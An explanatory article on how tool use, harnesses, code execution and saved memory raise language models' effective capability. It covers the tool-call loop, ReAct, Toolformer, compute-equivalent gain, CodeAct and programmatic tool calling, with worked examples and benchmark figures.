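# How tools and saved memory extend what language models can do

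## How a language model uses tools

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text likely to follow it. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. In 2022 these models mostly answered questions and drafted prose; by 2026 models of the same kind edit files, run programs and work through websites on a user's behalf. Better models account for some of that change. The rest comes from ordinary software that developers have put around the models, and from training the models to use it. In *Basics of LLM Tool Use and The Road to Today’s Agents*, a lecture from a course on training these models, Lambert treats a present-day language model as a combination of the trained network, the tools it can request, and the harness, which is the software that carries out those requests and returns the results to the network. Many writers call the harness a "scaffold".

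### Tokens, weights and the context window

Language models process text as tokens rather than words. A token may be a whole word, part of a word, a single character or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts the average token at about four characters of English, or three-quarters of a word. OpenAI's *How to count tokens with tiktoken* splits "tiktoken is great!" into six tokens: "t", "ik", "token", " is", " great" and "!". Each space is part of the token that follows it. Other models may split the same string differently, and the ratio of tokens to words can vary by language.

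To write a reply, the model calculates how probable each possible next token is, given all the tokens so far. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the calculation again. Training sets the model's weights, the many numbers that govern this calculation, and they stay fixed in ordinary use. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), represents the model as a function, f(p) → a, which turns a prompt p into an answer a. Because f doesn't change between calls, the second prompt must include anything the second call needs from the first.

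Chat products hide the model's lack of memory by sending the conversation again each time. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers who connect their own software to Claude, calls the service "stateless" by default, meaning that the programmer sends the full history with every request. The programmer may make up Claude's earlier replies, because the model has no record to check them against. A feature in beta testing lets Anthropic's servers hold the conversation instead, but the stored conversation expires five minutes after the last request. The feature changes only where the conversation is stored, and the model's weights still retain none of it.

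The context window limits how much history a request can carry. It is the largest number of tokens a model can take into account at once, including both the input and the reply. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to working memory, as opposed to the much larger body of text the model trained on. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5* lists a window of one million tokens for that model, roughly 750,000 English words, and a single reply can use up to 128,000 of those tokens. Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall decline as the token count grows, which it calls "context rot". In the standard design of these models, computation also rises with the square of the length.

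*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on agents that carry out long tasks, treats a large context window and lasting memory as independent properties. A system can have an enormous window and still start every session with nothing saved from earlier ones.

### One tool call, step by step

Lambert gives two examples of requests that a model cannot fulfil alone. If asked who the president is today, it can only draw on training text that stops at some past date. If asked to move the research papers in a downloads folder and rename them by date, it can describe those actions but not perform them. A tool call solves both problems. It is structured text in which the model requests that outside software do something and return the result. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model "never runs anything on its own."

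Suppose someone has a file, rainfall.csv, with a year of daily measurements, and wants the average of the column rain_mm. The harness first puts the question and a description of a tool in the prompt. The description gives the tool's name, say run_python, a sentence on what it does, and a schema, which formally specifies the inputs it accepts. Here the only input is program text. OpenAI's *Function calling* explains that the company's software inserts such descriptions into the system message, the standing instructions at the start of the prompt, in a syntax the model was trained on. The descriptions therefore take up room in the context window. OpenAI suggests offering fewer than 20 tools at the start of a turn, partly to save room and partly because models choose more accurately from a short list.

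The model now produces a request in place of an answer. Stripped to the fields that Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* lists (an identifier, the tool's name and the input), it might look like this:

```
{
  "id": "call_01",
  "name": "run_python",
  "input": {"code": "import pandas as pd; print(pd.read_csv('rainfall.csv')['rain_mm'].mean())"}
}
```

The request is only text, so nothing has happened to the file yet, and the model has stopped generating. The harness reads the request, takes out the line of code and runs it on a computer that can open rainfall.csv. The program prints a number, say 2.31. The harness labels this result with the request's identifier, adds it to the end of the conversation, and sends everything to the model again: the tool description, the question, the model's own request and the result. The model then writes that the average was 2.31 millimetres a day.

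Only the program and its one-line output entered the context window, not the 365 measurements. An interpreter, the software that executes Python, computed the sum exactly. Without it, the model would have had to predict the digits of the answer token by token.

A tool's code may run on the developer's computers or on those of the model's provider. Anthropic, for example, runs web searches and some code on its own servers, and the developer receives only the results. In either case, the model has access to the tool's description and results but not its inner workings. Providers can also restrict the choice of next token so that every request fits the schema, though a request that fits can still contain mistakes, such as the wrong column name.

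Anthropic advises against using tools for summaries, translations and general-knowledge questions, which a model can handle from its training alone. It also advises against them for trivial requests, because an extra round trip to the model can take longer than the work itself.

### The loop that makes an agent

Suppose the column in the rainfall file is actually called "precip". The program fails, and the harness returns the error message as the result. The model will then probably request a list of the column names, and after that make a new request with the name corrected. No person has to step in. The harness runs any tool call in the model's reply, adds the result and calls the model again, until a reply contains no tool call. It then stops and shows that reply to the user. Lambert writes the whole procedure in about a dozen lines of code. Working versions also need to handle replies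 cut off by a length limit, refusals, and loops that would otherwise run indefinitely.

A model and a harness working in such a loop towards a goal make an agent, though usage varies. Van Duijn and colleagues define an agentic language model as the model plus its harness, whereas Chen and colleagues use "agent" for the model and its prompting, and treat the harness as something around the agent. The broader sense is more useful for discussing what the combination can do.

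Because the model is stateless, the harness resends the history on every pass through the loop, with the latest step added. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, the twentieth request carries about 40,000, and the twenty requests together about 420,000. A long task can fill even a very large context window, so harnesses shorten bulky results and replace old history with a summary (compaction). They also limit which files the agent may access and which commands it may run.

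### From ReAct to trained tool use

The pattern of act, observe and repeat, with written reasoning in between, goes back to *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). Researchers had already built models that browsed the web, and others had shown that models answer better when they write out their reasoning first, but these lines of work had mostly been separate until ReAct combined them. In the paper's notation, an agent at step t has a context c_t, made up of all its observations and actions so far, and chooses its next action from a set A. ReAct enlarges that set to A ∪ L, where L is the whole of language. An action from L, called a "thought", is added to the context, so that c_{t+1} = (c_t, thought), but it changes nothing in the outside world and brings back no observation. Later steps can build on the thought, so a system with no other place to keep a plan can carry it forward by writing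 it down.

Yao and colleagues tested ReAct mainly on Google's PaLM-540B, which they did not train. They put a few worked examples in its prompt and gave it three actions: search for a Wikipedia page, look up a string on it, and finish with an answer. On FEVER, a test of checking factual claims, ReAct scored 60.9% against 56.3% for reasoning without tools. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one article, it scored 27.4% against 29.4%. The researchers read a sample of the HotpotQA attempts by hand. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures without tools and none of ReAct's. But 47% of ReAct's failures were reasoning errors, against 16% without tools, and these included runs in which the model kept repeating the same thought and action. Another 23% of its failures followed searches that found nothing useful. The best scores on both tests came from combining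 the two methods, switching from one to the other when the first seemed to be failing.

ReAct did much better on two interactive tasks, a text game set in a household (ALFWorld) and a simulated online shop (WebShop), where it beat systems trained specifically for those tasks by 34 and 10 percentage points respectively. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) uses further experiments to attribute the success on tasks such as ALFWorld to the close resemblance between the prompt's examples and the task at hand, not to mixing thought with action. In those experiments, changes as small as swapping in synonyms hurt performance. This is a serious objection to ReAct as a way of writing prompts, but it matters less for the loop itself, because a model still needs some action to reach Wikipedia and developers soon stopped relying on examples in the prompt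 to teach the skill.

Yao and colleagues found that smaller versions of PaLM did worse with ReAct than with the other methods tested when they had only examples in the prompt. After further training on 3,000 successful runs, ReAct became the best method for these models, and the trained version with 8 billion weights beat every prompting method on the version with 62 billion. A few months later, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, trained a model to decide when to call a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and other tools. They had the model insert possible calls into ordinary text, ran the calls, and kept only those whose results made the text that followed easier to predict. Training on the text with these calls produced a model that was often competitive with much larger ones.

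Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts whole tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, made tool calls during its reasoning, before it began its answer. Lambert, in *Tool Use & Function Calling*, calls this a substantial step-change and gives the example of a request for the 50th Fibonacci number. Partway through its reasoning, the model writes a short program, the harness inserts the output, 12586269025, and the model continues reasoning. During training, developers exclude the inserted output from the calculation that adjusts the weights, so the model learns to use results rather than predict them.

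The scale of this training has grown quickly. For Kimi K3, an open model from July 2026, the developers created more than 51 million sandboxes (isolated practice computers), and a single attempt could involve thousands of tool calls. Lambert reports that the model scored higher and took more steps as it received more of this training.

Some of what a model learns this way applies only to one harness. In an experiment that Lambert cites, NVIDIA trained the same model on the same tasks through two harnesses. The model's score on a set of software repairs rose from 3.8% to 26.4% with the harness it had at first handled poorly, but only from 34.6% to 35.2% with the one it already handled well. Most of the larger gain therefore seems to have come from learning to use the harness rather than from getting better at repairing software.

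Tools have become easier to reuse with different models. The Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024, sets a common format for outside systems to provide functions, data and prompt templates to the software around a model, and for that software to use them. A developer can build one interface to a database or a calendar and use it with models from different companies.

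### Code, files and the screen

Anthropic publishes schemas for a few common tools, which run commands, edit files, keep notes, and control a desktop or a browser. It has trained Claude on thousands of successful runs with these tools. Together, the tools give a model three things it lacks on its own.

Running code lets a model compute exactly. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a "knowing-doing gap", in which a model writes out a correct algorithm but makes mistakes when it tries to follow the steps itself. An interpreter executes the steps as written. Files let a model keep information after the context window is cleared or the session ends, because a later call can read a saved note back in. Control of the screen, mouse and keyboard lets a model use software built for people. Many programs have windows, menus and buttons but no interface that other software can call, and an agent can operate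 them by working from screenshots and sending back clicks and keystrokes.

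## What it means to raise a model's effective capability

The same weights can fail a task alone and complete it with tools, so a statement about what a model can do is incomplete unless it describes the rest of the system. Effective capability is what a model achieves with a stated set of tools, memory and budget. It can be written as a score E(M, T, R, B) on a collection of tasks, where M is the model, T is the tools and the harness that runs them, R is the saved memory the agent starts with, and B is the budget, usually a limit on tokens, money or time.

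METR (2024), an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, ran agents on 195 tasks, such as building a small web service, repairing a faulty server and answering research questions. Each agent could use up to 500,000 tokens per task. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 succeeded about 30% of the time in a simple harness that ran only Python and shell commands. It succeeded about 38% of the time in an elaborate harness with browsing, file editing and a second model that picked the best of eight proposed actions at every step. In two open-source harnesses of the period, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, it did noticeably worse than in the simple one. GPT-4's success rate therefore depended on the harness, so none of these results measures the model alone.

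### Reach, reliability and cost

Suppose a new tool raises an agent's score on 100 tasks from 40 to 50. The agent may have gained reach, because it can now do ten tasks it could never do before. It may have gained reliability, because its chance of success on each task rose from 40% to 50%. Or it may always have been able to do the extra ten tasks, but only with more resources than the test allowed, and the tool reduced the resources needed to within the limit.

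Repeated attempts help distinguish whether a model can solve a problem at all from how reliably it solves it. If a model succeeds on each independent attempt with probability p, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model with p = 0.05 will succeed at least once in 50 attempts about 92% of the time, whereas a model with p = 0 never will. Researchers call the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts "pass@k". If a tool only made a model more reliable, its advantage on this measure would tend to disappear as k grew. Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, report that a model with a Python interpreter clearly beat its text-only counterpart on pass@k in competition mathematics, including on problems that call for insight more than heavy computation.

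Lin and Xu also give a formal argument that tools extend reach. They define a trajectory as everything from the question to the answer, including tool results, and consider the set of trajectories that a system produces with probability at least ε. A model with a tool can ignore it, so it can still produce every trajectory that the text-only model can. To show that it can also produce more, they imagine a problem whose solution requires the output of a black box that assigns a random m-bit string to each input. The tool returns this string, but a model without the tool has to guess it and succeeds with probability 2^−m, or about one in a million for m = 20. For large enough m, the probability of the correct trajectory is below ε without the tool but above ε with it.

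The text-only probability in this proof is tiny but never zero, so whether the gain counts as reach or as a very large gain in reliability depends on the choice of ε. Similarly, a tool that saves tokens also extends reach when the text-only strategy no longer fits the token budget. Lin and Xu call a strategy feasible under a budget of B tokens if the model has some chance of carrying it out within B, counting the prompt, the model's own text and everything that passes to and from the tool. A Python loop that checks ten million numbers takes a few dozen tokens to write. Checking them one by one in prose takes at least ten million, more than a one-million-token window can hold. For any fixed budget, there is a problem size beyond which only the program fits.

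Giving a model a tool may make some of its answers worse, even when the model doesn't use the tool. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026), a study of models that can crop and enlarge parts of an image, compares each model's answers with and without access to the tool. Some answers go from wrong to right after the model calls the tool ("call gain"), and others go from right to wrong ("call harm"). Answers can also change in either direction when the tool is available but the model doesn't call it ("schema gain" and "schema harm"). A net improvement of five points may therefore consist of eight points gained and three lost.

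### Tools, training and tokens

METR's experiment also shows how much depends on training, since tools helped little when a model had not learned to act as an agent. With the same simple harness and the same two tools, the version of GPT-4 that had only learned to predict text succeeded about 5% of the time. OpenAI's further training raised this by 26 percentage points, roughly as much as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in the elaborate harness. METR's own work on the harness added 8 points, too few to rule out chance. The 26 points may be an overestimate, because METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the version without that further training. All of these models date from 2023.

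Even the 8 points have several possible causes, because METR had improved the prompts, added tools, trained the second model on 8,947 human ratings, and used more computation on each step. To separate the effect of a tool from that of training, an experimenter needs at least four measurements at the same token budget: the model before and after training, each with and without the tool.

*Tool-to-Self* (2026) measured how much tools improved a model's accuracy as it learned to use them on images. The improvement peaked early, at 0.064, then fell to 0.036 while the overall score was still rising. The researchers infer that the model had learned to do part of the tools' work itself. They also identify a limit on what a model can learn to do without tools. Software shrinks each image to a set number of pixels before the model processes it, which can destroy small details. Training on the shrunken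 image can't recover those details, but a tool that enlarges part of the original can.

Something similar holds for harnesses. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) tested whether "student" models without a harness could match a model in one. Students of the same size stayed behind. Larger students, longer written reasoning and simpler harnesses narrowed or closed the gap. The paper attributes the gap to the fact that a harness which carries out a search performs more steps in sequence than a model can when it writes little before answering. The proof relies on NL ⊄ TC⁰, an unproven conjecture in complexity theory. Roughly, the conjecture is that circuits of a fixed depth cannot solve every problem of the type "does a route connect these two points in a network?"

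Generating more tokens can raise a model's score without new tools or further training. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, give the example of AlphaCode, a system that writes many candidate programs for each problem and submits a few. A version with 300 million weights that wrote a million candidates outperformed one with 9 billion weights that wrote a thousand, although the larger version took about 100 times as much computation to train.

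This makes a single test result hard to interpret. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's score on a test and the score it would get with a better harness. Nobody can measure the whole gap, because nobody knows the best possible harness. Testers can only try improvements and see how much the score changes. METR took its small gain as tentative evidence that dramatic improvements are hard to find once a developer has trained a model well for this kind of work, but it still expected substantial room for improvement. It could not retrain the model freely, and it did not try several obvious techniques.

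### Four hard cases

Adding a tool doesn't change a model's weights, so strictly speaking it doesn't make the model itself more capable. It is more useful to ask whether the model and tool together can do more, and how much of that depends on the model. Trying new tasks of the same kind and putting a much weaker model in the same harness both help answer these questions.

A calculator passes both tests. A model with a calculator is more capable at any problem that involves arithmetic, including sums nobody has tried before. The model still has to work out which sum to do, and a weaker model may fail to. Davidson and colleagues note that small versions of Toolformer struggled to learn to use their tools at all.

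If a model has a file containing the answers to an exam, its score will approach 100%, but it will be no better at the subject, and its score would drop again on a new exam. It has shown only that it can find and copy text. An engineer's handbook also contains answers, but it raises effective capability because it will still be available and relevant when new tasks arrive.

Many real cases fall between the handbook and the answer sheet. RETRO, a system that looks up similar passages in a large database while it predicts text, matched the benefit of 43 times more training compute on one dataset but gained almost nothing on two others. Lifland, Becker and Campos, in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, point out that the 43-fold figure came from text with very similar passages in the training corpus. Lin and Xu's black box is also an answer sheet, since it returns a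 string that no reasoning could produce. Their proof applies equally to a calculator and to stolen exam answers, so greater reach in their sense does not show that a system has gained a useful ability.

A small model with a tool that calls a stronger model can be about as capable as the stronger model. If the small model only forwards each question and returns the reply, it contributes nothing, because a one-line program would do as well. But if it divides up the task, delegates one difficult step and checks the result, it contributes some of the capability, and replacing it with a weaker model will show how much. In either case, the budget has to include the stronger model's tokens.

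The answer changes if the stronger model only helps in advance. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) reports that harnesses built by stronger models raised GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy more than a harness it had built for itself. GPT-5.4-mini became more capable in combination with those harnesses, because it could use them without the models that built them. But the largest gains came with harnesses that had the task's structure written into them, so they may not carry over to tasks with a different structure. A stronger model can also help train a weaker one. Microsoft trained Orca, a small model, on detailed explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. This changed Orca's weights, so Orca itself became more capable.

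A person answering behind the interface extends what the organisation can do, but not what the model can do. The person does the difficult step, so the system works at the person's speed and for the person's wages, and running a thousand copies of the model would require many more people. However, not every system that includes a person should be discounted. Davidson and colleagues describe a chemistry agent that planned experiments, wrote code for a laboratory robot and drafted instructions for human handlers. The handlers only did manual work, so the planning counts towards the agent's capability.

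### Compute-equivalent gain

Ten points on a mathematics test and ten points on a coding test may represent very different amounts of progress. Davidson and colleagues convert both into a common unit, training compute, which is the amount of calculation used to train a model. An ordinary model with training compute C scores S(C), and the same model scores S′ after an enhancement. An ordinary model would need training compute C′ to reach that same score, so S(C′) = S′. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

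Take an invented case in which a model scores 40 with compute C, and a model with ten times the compute scores 60. A tool lifts the first model from 40 to 50. If scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, then

S(C′) = 40 + 20 × log₁₀(C′/C).

Setting this equal to 50 gives log₁₀(C′/C) = 0.5, so C′/C = 10^0.5, or about 3.2. The tool raised the score as much as training with 3.2 times the compute would have.

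Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own. They searched published results for cases in which a smaller model with an enhancement beat a larger model without it, and took the ratio of the two models' training compute as a lower bound on the gain. Toolformer, for example, outscored GPT-3 on several tests after about one-twentieth of the training compute, which gives a gain of more than 20. Where no such pair existed, they sometimes fitted a curve to the scores, as in the invented case. They sorted the enhancements into five types:

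| Type | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer | Over 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates; none on translation | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting | Asking for step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| Scaffolding | An agent that searches over possible actions | Over 10 on a coding test | None | About 80 times |
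| Choice of solution | A second model that rates 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics test | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| Data | Training on coding puzzles the model wrote itself | Over 22 on a coding test | About 0.04% | Unchanged |

Most of the gains in the survey were more than fivefold, and some were more than twentyfold. Epoch AI's web summary of the same title condenses this to gains of 5 to 20 times at less than 1% of the cost of training. But the 1% covers only extra training, and a technique that adds no training cost may make every later use of the model far more expensive. The figure also leaves out human work. One of the surveyed methods needed people to judge 800,000 steps of reasoning, which would take more than 1,100 hours at five seconds each.

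### Objections and later estimates

A compute-equivalent gain is specific to a task. Toolformer's gain was over 20 on arithmetic and about 7 on general questions, but it had no gain on translation, even though it had a translation tool. Researchers also tend to publish the tests on which their method does well.

The figure depends as much on how quickly ordinary models improve as on the enhancement. If the model with ten times the compute in the invented case had scored 45 instead of 60, the same ten-point improvement would have counted as a gain of 100. If it had scored 40, the gain would have had no finite value. Davidson and colleagues had this problem with Minerva, a model that Google trained further on scientific text. From a fitted line, they estimated a gain of 1,200,000 on one mathematics test when Minerva also took a majority vote among its answers, and they called some of these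 estimates implausibly high. When they re-estimated the gain from step-by-step reasoning, using data from models whose developers had probably balanced size and training data better, the results were mostly between 1.2 and 2, compared with an original estimate of about 9 or more on many tests.

Compute-equivalent gain is undefined for some tasks. A model that can only write text cannot book a flight, however much training it receives, so no C′ exists. Lifland and colleagues gave the example of a then-hypothetical GPT-6, which without internet access would probably struggle to beat GPT-4 with access at tasks that require acting on the internet. The measure can therefore capture improvements in reliability but not the clearest improvements in reach, which are often the reason for adding a tool. For this reason, Davidson and colleagues gave no figure for many of the agents in their survey.

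The gains from several enhancements don't simply multiply. Lifland and colleagues, writing for the risk-assessment group SaferAI, roughly estimated the gains on an "average task" as factors of 8 for web browsing, 2 for retrieval and 7 for Toolformer's set of tools. Multiplying these gives 112, but Lifland and colleagues put the combined gain at 16 because the tools overlap. They warned that such figures involved a lot of guesswork.

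Later work has applied the measure to reasoning models, which learn to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) estimates a gain of around 10 on mathematics and science tests, with individual estimates between 1 and 100. Based on a comparison of two versions of Claude, it attributes roughly equal shares of the gain to the training and to the extra tokens. The two factors multiply, so an even split of a tenfold gain would be about 3.2 from each. The split assumes that the newer version was essentially the older one with reasoning training added, which Anthropic has not confirmed. These estimates do not cover tools.

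The gain can also change with the size of the model. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) discusses experiments that compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. The transformer's advantage was 6.3 times at 10^15 training operations and 26 times at 3 × 10^16. Extending the trend to the scale of large models gives an advantage of more than 20,000 times, but this means extrapolating across about five orders of magnitude. Likewise, the gain from a tool on a small model may be a poor guide to its gain on a large one. Lifland and colleagues came to recommend that forecasters work mostly with raw performance and use compute-equivalent gain only for small changes, if at all.

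## Running code and calling programming libraries

A Python interpreter can replace many separate tools. It can serve as a calculator or calendar, open files, and run programs that call other tools. It helps a language model in three ways. It calculates exactly, whereas a model predicts digits. Code libraries let the model write one line to run thousands of steps that another programmer has already written. A loop can also process thousands of records without loading them into the context window.

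### Exact computation

The idea is older than today's agents. Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022), in *PAL*, short for "program-aided language models", gave Codex, an OpenAI model trained on program code, a few worked word problems as examples. Each example set out its reasoning as lines of Python and left out the final answer. For a new problem the model wrote a program of the same kind, an ordinary interpreter ran it, and the output counted as the answer. If the question is how many jars remain when a warehouse with 4,816,205 boxes of 12 jars ships 3,977 boxes, the model might write:

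```
boxes = 4816205
boxes_left = boxes - 3977
jars_left = boxes_left * 12
answer = jars_left
```

The model has to work out what to subtract and what to multiply. It never has to produce the digits 57,746,736.

On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, Codex solved 65.6% when it reasoned in prose and 72.0% when it wrote programs. Half the numbers in that set are whole numbers from 0 to 8, so the arithmetic is rarely hard. Gao and colleagues then replaced one number in each question with a random integer of up to seven digits. Accuracy fell to 23.1% with prose and 61.2% with programs. (The paper's text gives slightly different figures, 20.1% and 61.5%.) In 16 of the 25 questions they checked, the model's prose reasoning was nearly identical to its reasoning for the small-number version, so most of these failures were probably arithmetic errors.

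PAL had the model write code instead of prose and had an interpreter do the calculation. In *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of these two changes by adding a condition in which the model writes a program and then works through it in text, without running it. They tested six models on 40 kinds of task, including sorting, arithmetic and problems on networks. The models got 17.2% right when reasoning in prose, 17.4% when working through their own programs, and 48.8% when Python ran the same programs, so writing code added almost nothing by itself. In 33.1% of cases, running the program gave the right answer and working through it did not, while the reverse happened in 1.6%. The models were small or fairly old, among them GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and a stronger model would probably follow short programs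 more accurately. But running the programs still had an advantage as the tasks got harder and the text-based methods got worse.

In line with Lin and Xu's result, *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) reports that an interpreter let models derived from Qwen2.5-Math-7B solve more problems from four sets of competition mathematics, even when the models had repeated attempts at each problem. It also reports that a model trained with an interpreter did significantly worse without it.

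*Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) describes a model trained only on examples that used tools. When it had no interpreter, it still wrote out a full Python routine, invented the output, and reasoned from that output as if it were evidence. It repeated this cycle until its text degenerated into near-identical lines. Mixing text-only examples into the training is meant to prevent this. If training has damaged a model's ability to work without code execution, the difference between its scores with and without the tool overstates what the tool adds. Some reported gains from tools disappear under stricter controls.

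### One call, many steps

Exact arithmetic would be useful even if the model had to write every step of the program, but code libraries usually contain the steps already. Suppose a charity wants to get the most benefit from its budget by choosing among 40 projects with different costs and benefits. There are about 1.1 trillion possible combinations of projects. With PuLP, a Python library for this kind of problem, a model can state the costs, the benefits and the budget in about a dozen lines, and a solver does the search. The model needs to recognise the type of problem and describe it correctly, but it doesn't need to know how the solver works.

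The programs in Tong and colleagues' experiment could call PuLP and four other scientific libraries, and the tasks included optimisation problems like this one. Some of the 31-point gain may therefore come from library functions rather than exact arithmetic.

A popular library also takes up very little of the context window. A conventional tool needs a description in the prompt, whereas a model's training data already includes thousands of programs that use the common Python libraries. *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows an agent built on Mistral-7B, a small open model, that processed a table with pandas, fitted a regression with scikit-learn and drew charts with Matplotlib, all without demonstrations in the prompt. When a line failed, the agent used Python's error message to correct the code.

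This advantage disappears for a private or little-known library, and a model may call functions that do not exist. *Beyond Plain MCP* (2026) points to software that checks generated code against a library's actual list of functions and catches such calls before the code runs.

Libraries can check answers as well as produce them. Lin and Xu list unit tests, algebra checkers and theorem provers among the tools that work as verifiers. After reasoning its way to a candidate solution to an equation, a model can substitute it back in with one line of Python and start again if the two sides differ.

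A model that calls a library still has to decide what to compute. *E-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on multi-step tasks in software products, measured how much code execution added for 11 models. The gains were largest where the agent had to retrieve every record, filter by several conditions or calculate totals. They were smaller where it had to choose the right threshold or work out which steps depended on others.

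### Code as a way of acting

In the standard design, an agent acts by writing a tool call in JSON, the format of labelled fields in the rainfall example. To find which of 30 shops sells a product at the lowest price, it writes 30 calls and reads 30 results. Wang and colleagues proposed CodeAct, in which every action is a piece of Python code and the tools are functions that the code can call. The agent can then loop over the shops, store the prices and pick the lowest in a single action.

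Wang and colleagues tested 17 models on 82 tasks that typically needed several tools, with at most ten turns per task. A version of GPT-4 from November 2023 succeeded on 74.4% of tasks when it called tools with code, 53.7% with a fixed text format and 52.4% with JSON. It also needed about two fewer turns on average with code. Code had the highest success rate, or tied for it, for 12 of the 17 models, but weaker models gained little. The highest success rate for any open model was 15.9%, with JSON. On simpler tasks where each action was a single call, code was still comparable or better for most models, perhaps because their training data contained so much of it. The stronger closed models did well with JSON on these tasks, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the developers had trained those models to use it.

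By 2026 every major developer trained its models heavily on JSON calls, which might have erased the advantage of code. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with 14 models from OpenAI and Anthropic on 309 tasks from BFCL v4, a standard test of tool calling. Code matched or beat JSON for 11 of the 14 models. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 72.2% with JSON to 82.8% with code, but most of the other gains were a few points. Only Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra had gains large enough that the margins of error for code and JSON did not overlap.

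Code and JSON differed most clearly when a task required many simultaneous calls. Claude Sonnet 5 stopped issuing calls when a task required more than about 70 in JSON, but a script still issued all 100 in the largest test. In the main test's parallel-call categories, though, code did 14.1 points worse on average, partly because three OpenAI models wrote faulty scripts.

The functions in this test were stand-ins that only recorded their inputs, so a model writing a script had to work out for itself any earlier result that a later call needed. The test therefore measures whether models can write calls correctly in code, but it leaves out much of what makes code useful, because a real program can pass one tool's output straight to the next. Patel and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which restricting agents to code changed their success on programming tasks by less than 3 points. On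 this evidence, writing actions as code helps most when there are many calls to combine, and may make little difference otherwise.

### Records that stay outside the window

Suppose a company wants to know which of its 20 engineers went over their travel budget last quarter, and its expense system holds 2,000 records of about 50 tokens each. If the agent fetches them through ordinary tool calls, all the records enter the context window, which takes

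2,000 × 50 = 100,000 tokens.

A model can add up each person's expenses by reading the records, or it can write a 200-token script that fetches the records, totals them by person, compares the totals with the budgets and prints the names of those who overspent. If the printed result takes 300 tokens, the script approach uses 500 tokens in all, one two-hundredth as many as reading the records.

With 20,000 records, the direct method would need a million tokens, as much as the largest common context windows hold, but the script would stay the same length. The script also saves tokens at every later step, because the harness resends the history each time. Reading ten records directly takes 500 tokens, so with fewer than ten, the script uses more tokens than the direct method.

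Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) uses the same scenario to present what the company calls programmatic tool calling. Its version reduces 200 kilobytes of expense data to one kilobyte of results, the same 200-to-1 ratio.

Anthropic's developer guide *Programmatic tool calling* describes how Claude can call tools from code. The developer marks certain tools as callable from code, and Anthropic's software presents them to Claude as Python functions. Claude writes a script, which runs in an isolated container on Anthropic's computers. Whenever the script reaches one of these functions, it pauses and sends a request to the developer's software, which performs the lookup and returns the data to the script. When the script finishes, only its printed output enters Claude's context window. One script can therefore perform twenty lookups that would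 otherwise require twenty round trips to the model.

Measured savings are much smaller than 200 to 1. Anthropic's own figures cover several kinds of work:

| Work | Tokens or cost | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Complex research tasks (2025) | 37% fewer tokens | Not given for the same tasks |
| Project management with 75 tools | About 38% fewer input tokens | Unchanged |
| Web research | 24% fewer input tokens | 11% better on average |
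| Customer service (τ²-bench) | About 8% higher cost | Unchanged |
| Customers' requests with 10 to 49 tools | Typically 20–40% fewer tokens | Not given |

In the first row, average token use fell from 43,588 to 27,297. A script can only save the tokens that tool results would have taken up. The instructions, tool descriptions and the model's reasoning still have to fit in the context window, and they probably make up much of the remaining use. In the customer-service test, the agent makes only one or two calls per turn and has to consider each result before the next call, so it has no calls to put in a loop and a script only adds overhead.

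Anthropic also reported modest gains in accuracy in 2025, from 25.6% to 28.5% on an internal test of finding information and from 46.5% to 51.2% on a public test of general assistants. These are a vendor's results for its own product, but the company also describes the case where the feature costs more and brings no benefit, and it recommends that developers first measure token use on a sample of their own traffic.

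Some work cannot go into a script. Searching 2,000 complaints for the word "lawyer", for example, will miss many that sound like threats to sue, so a person or a model has to read the text. Anthropic advises against programmatic calling when the model should reason about all the intermediate results.

### Facts in the weights and facts in a database

A database query is also a short piece of code, and it raises a similar question about storage. A developer who wants a model to know the birthplaces of a million people could train the facts into its weights or train it to look them up. In *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*, Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues (2025) call these in-weight and in-tool learning, and prove that only in-weight learning limits how many facts the model can recall.

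They define a fact as a name, an attribute and a value, such as a person, "birthplace" and "Germany". Let N be the number of names, and let attribute a have V_a possible values. Any name can have any combination of values, so a developer may need the model to store any one of (∏ V_a)^N different sets of facts. A model with P parameters (another word for weights) of b bits each can take at most 2^(bP) different forms. Each set of facts requires a different form, since a model that answers correctly for one set would be wrong somewhere on another. There must therefore be at least as many forms as sets, and taking logarithms gives

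P ≥ (N / b) × Σ log₂ V_a.

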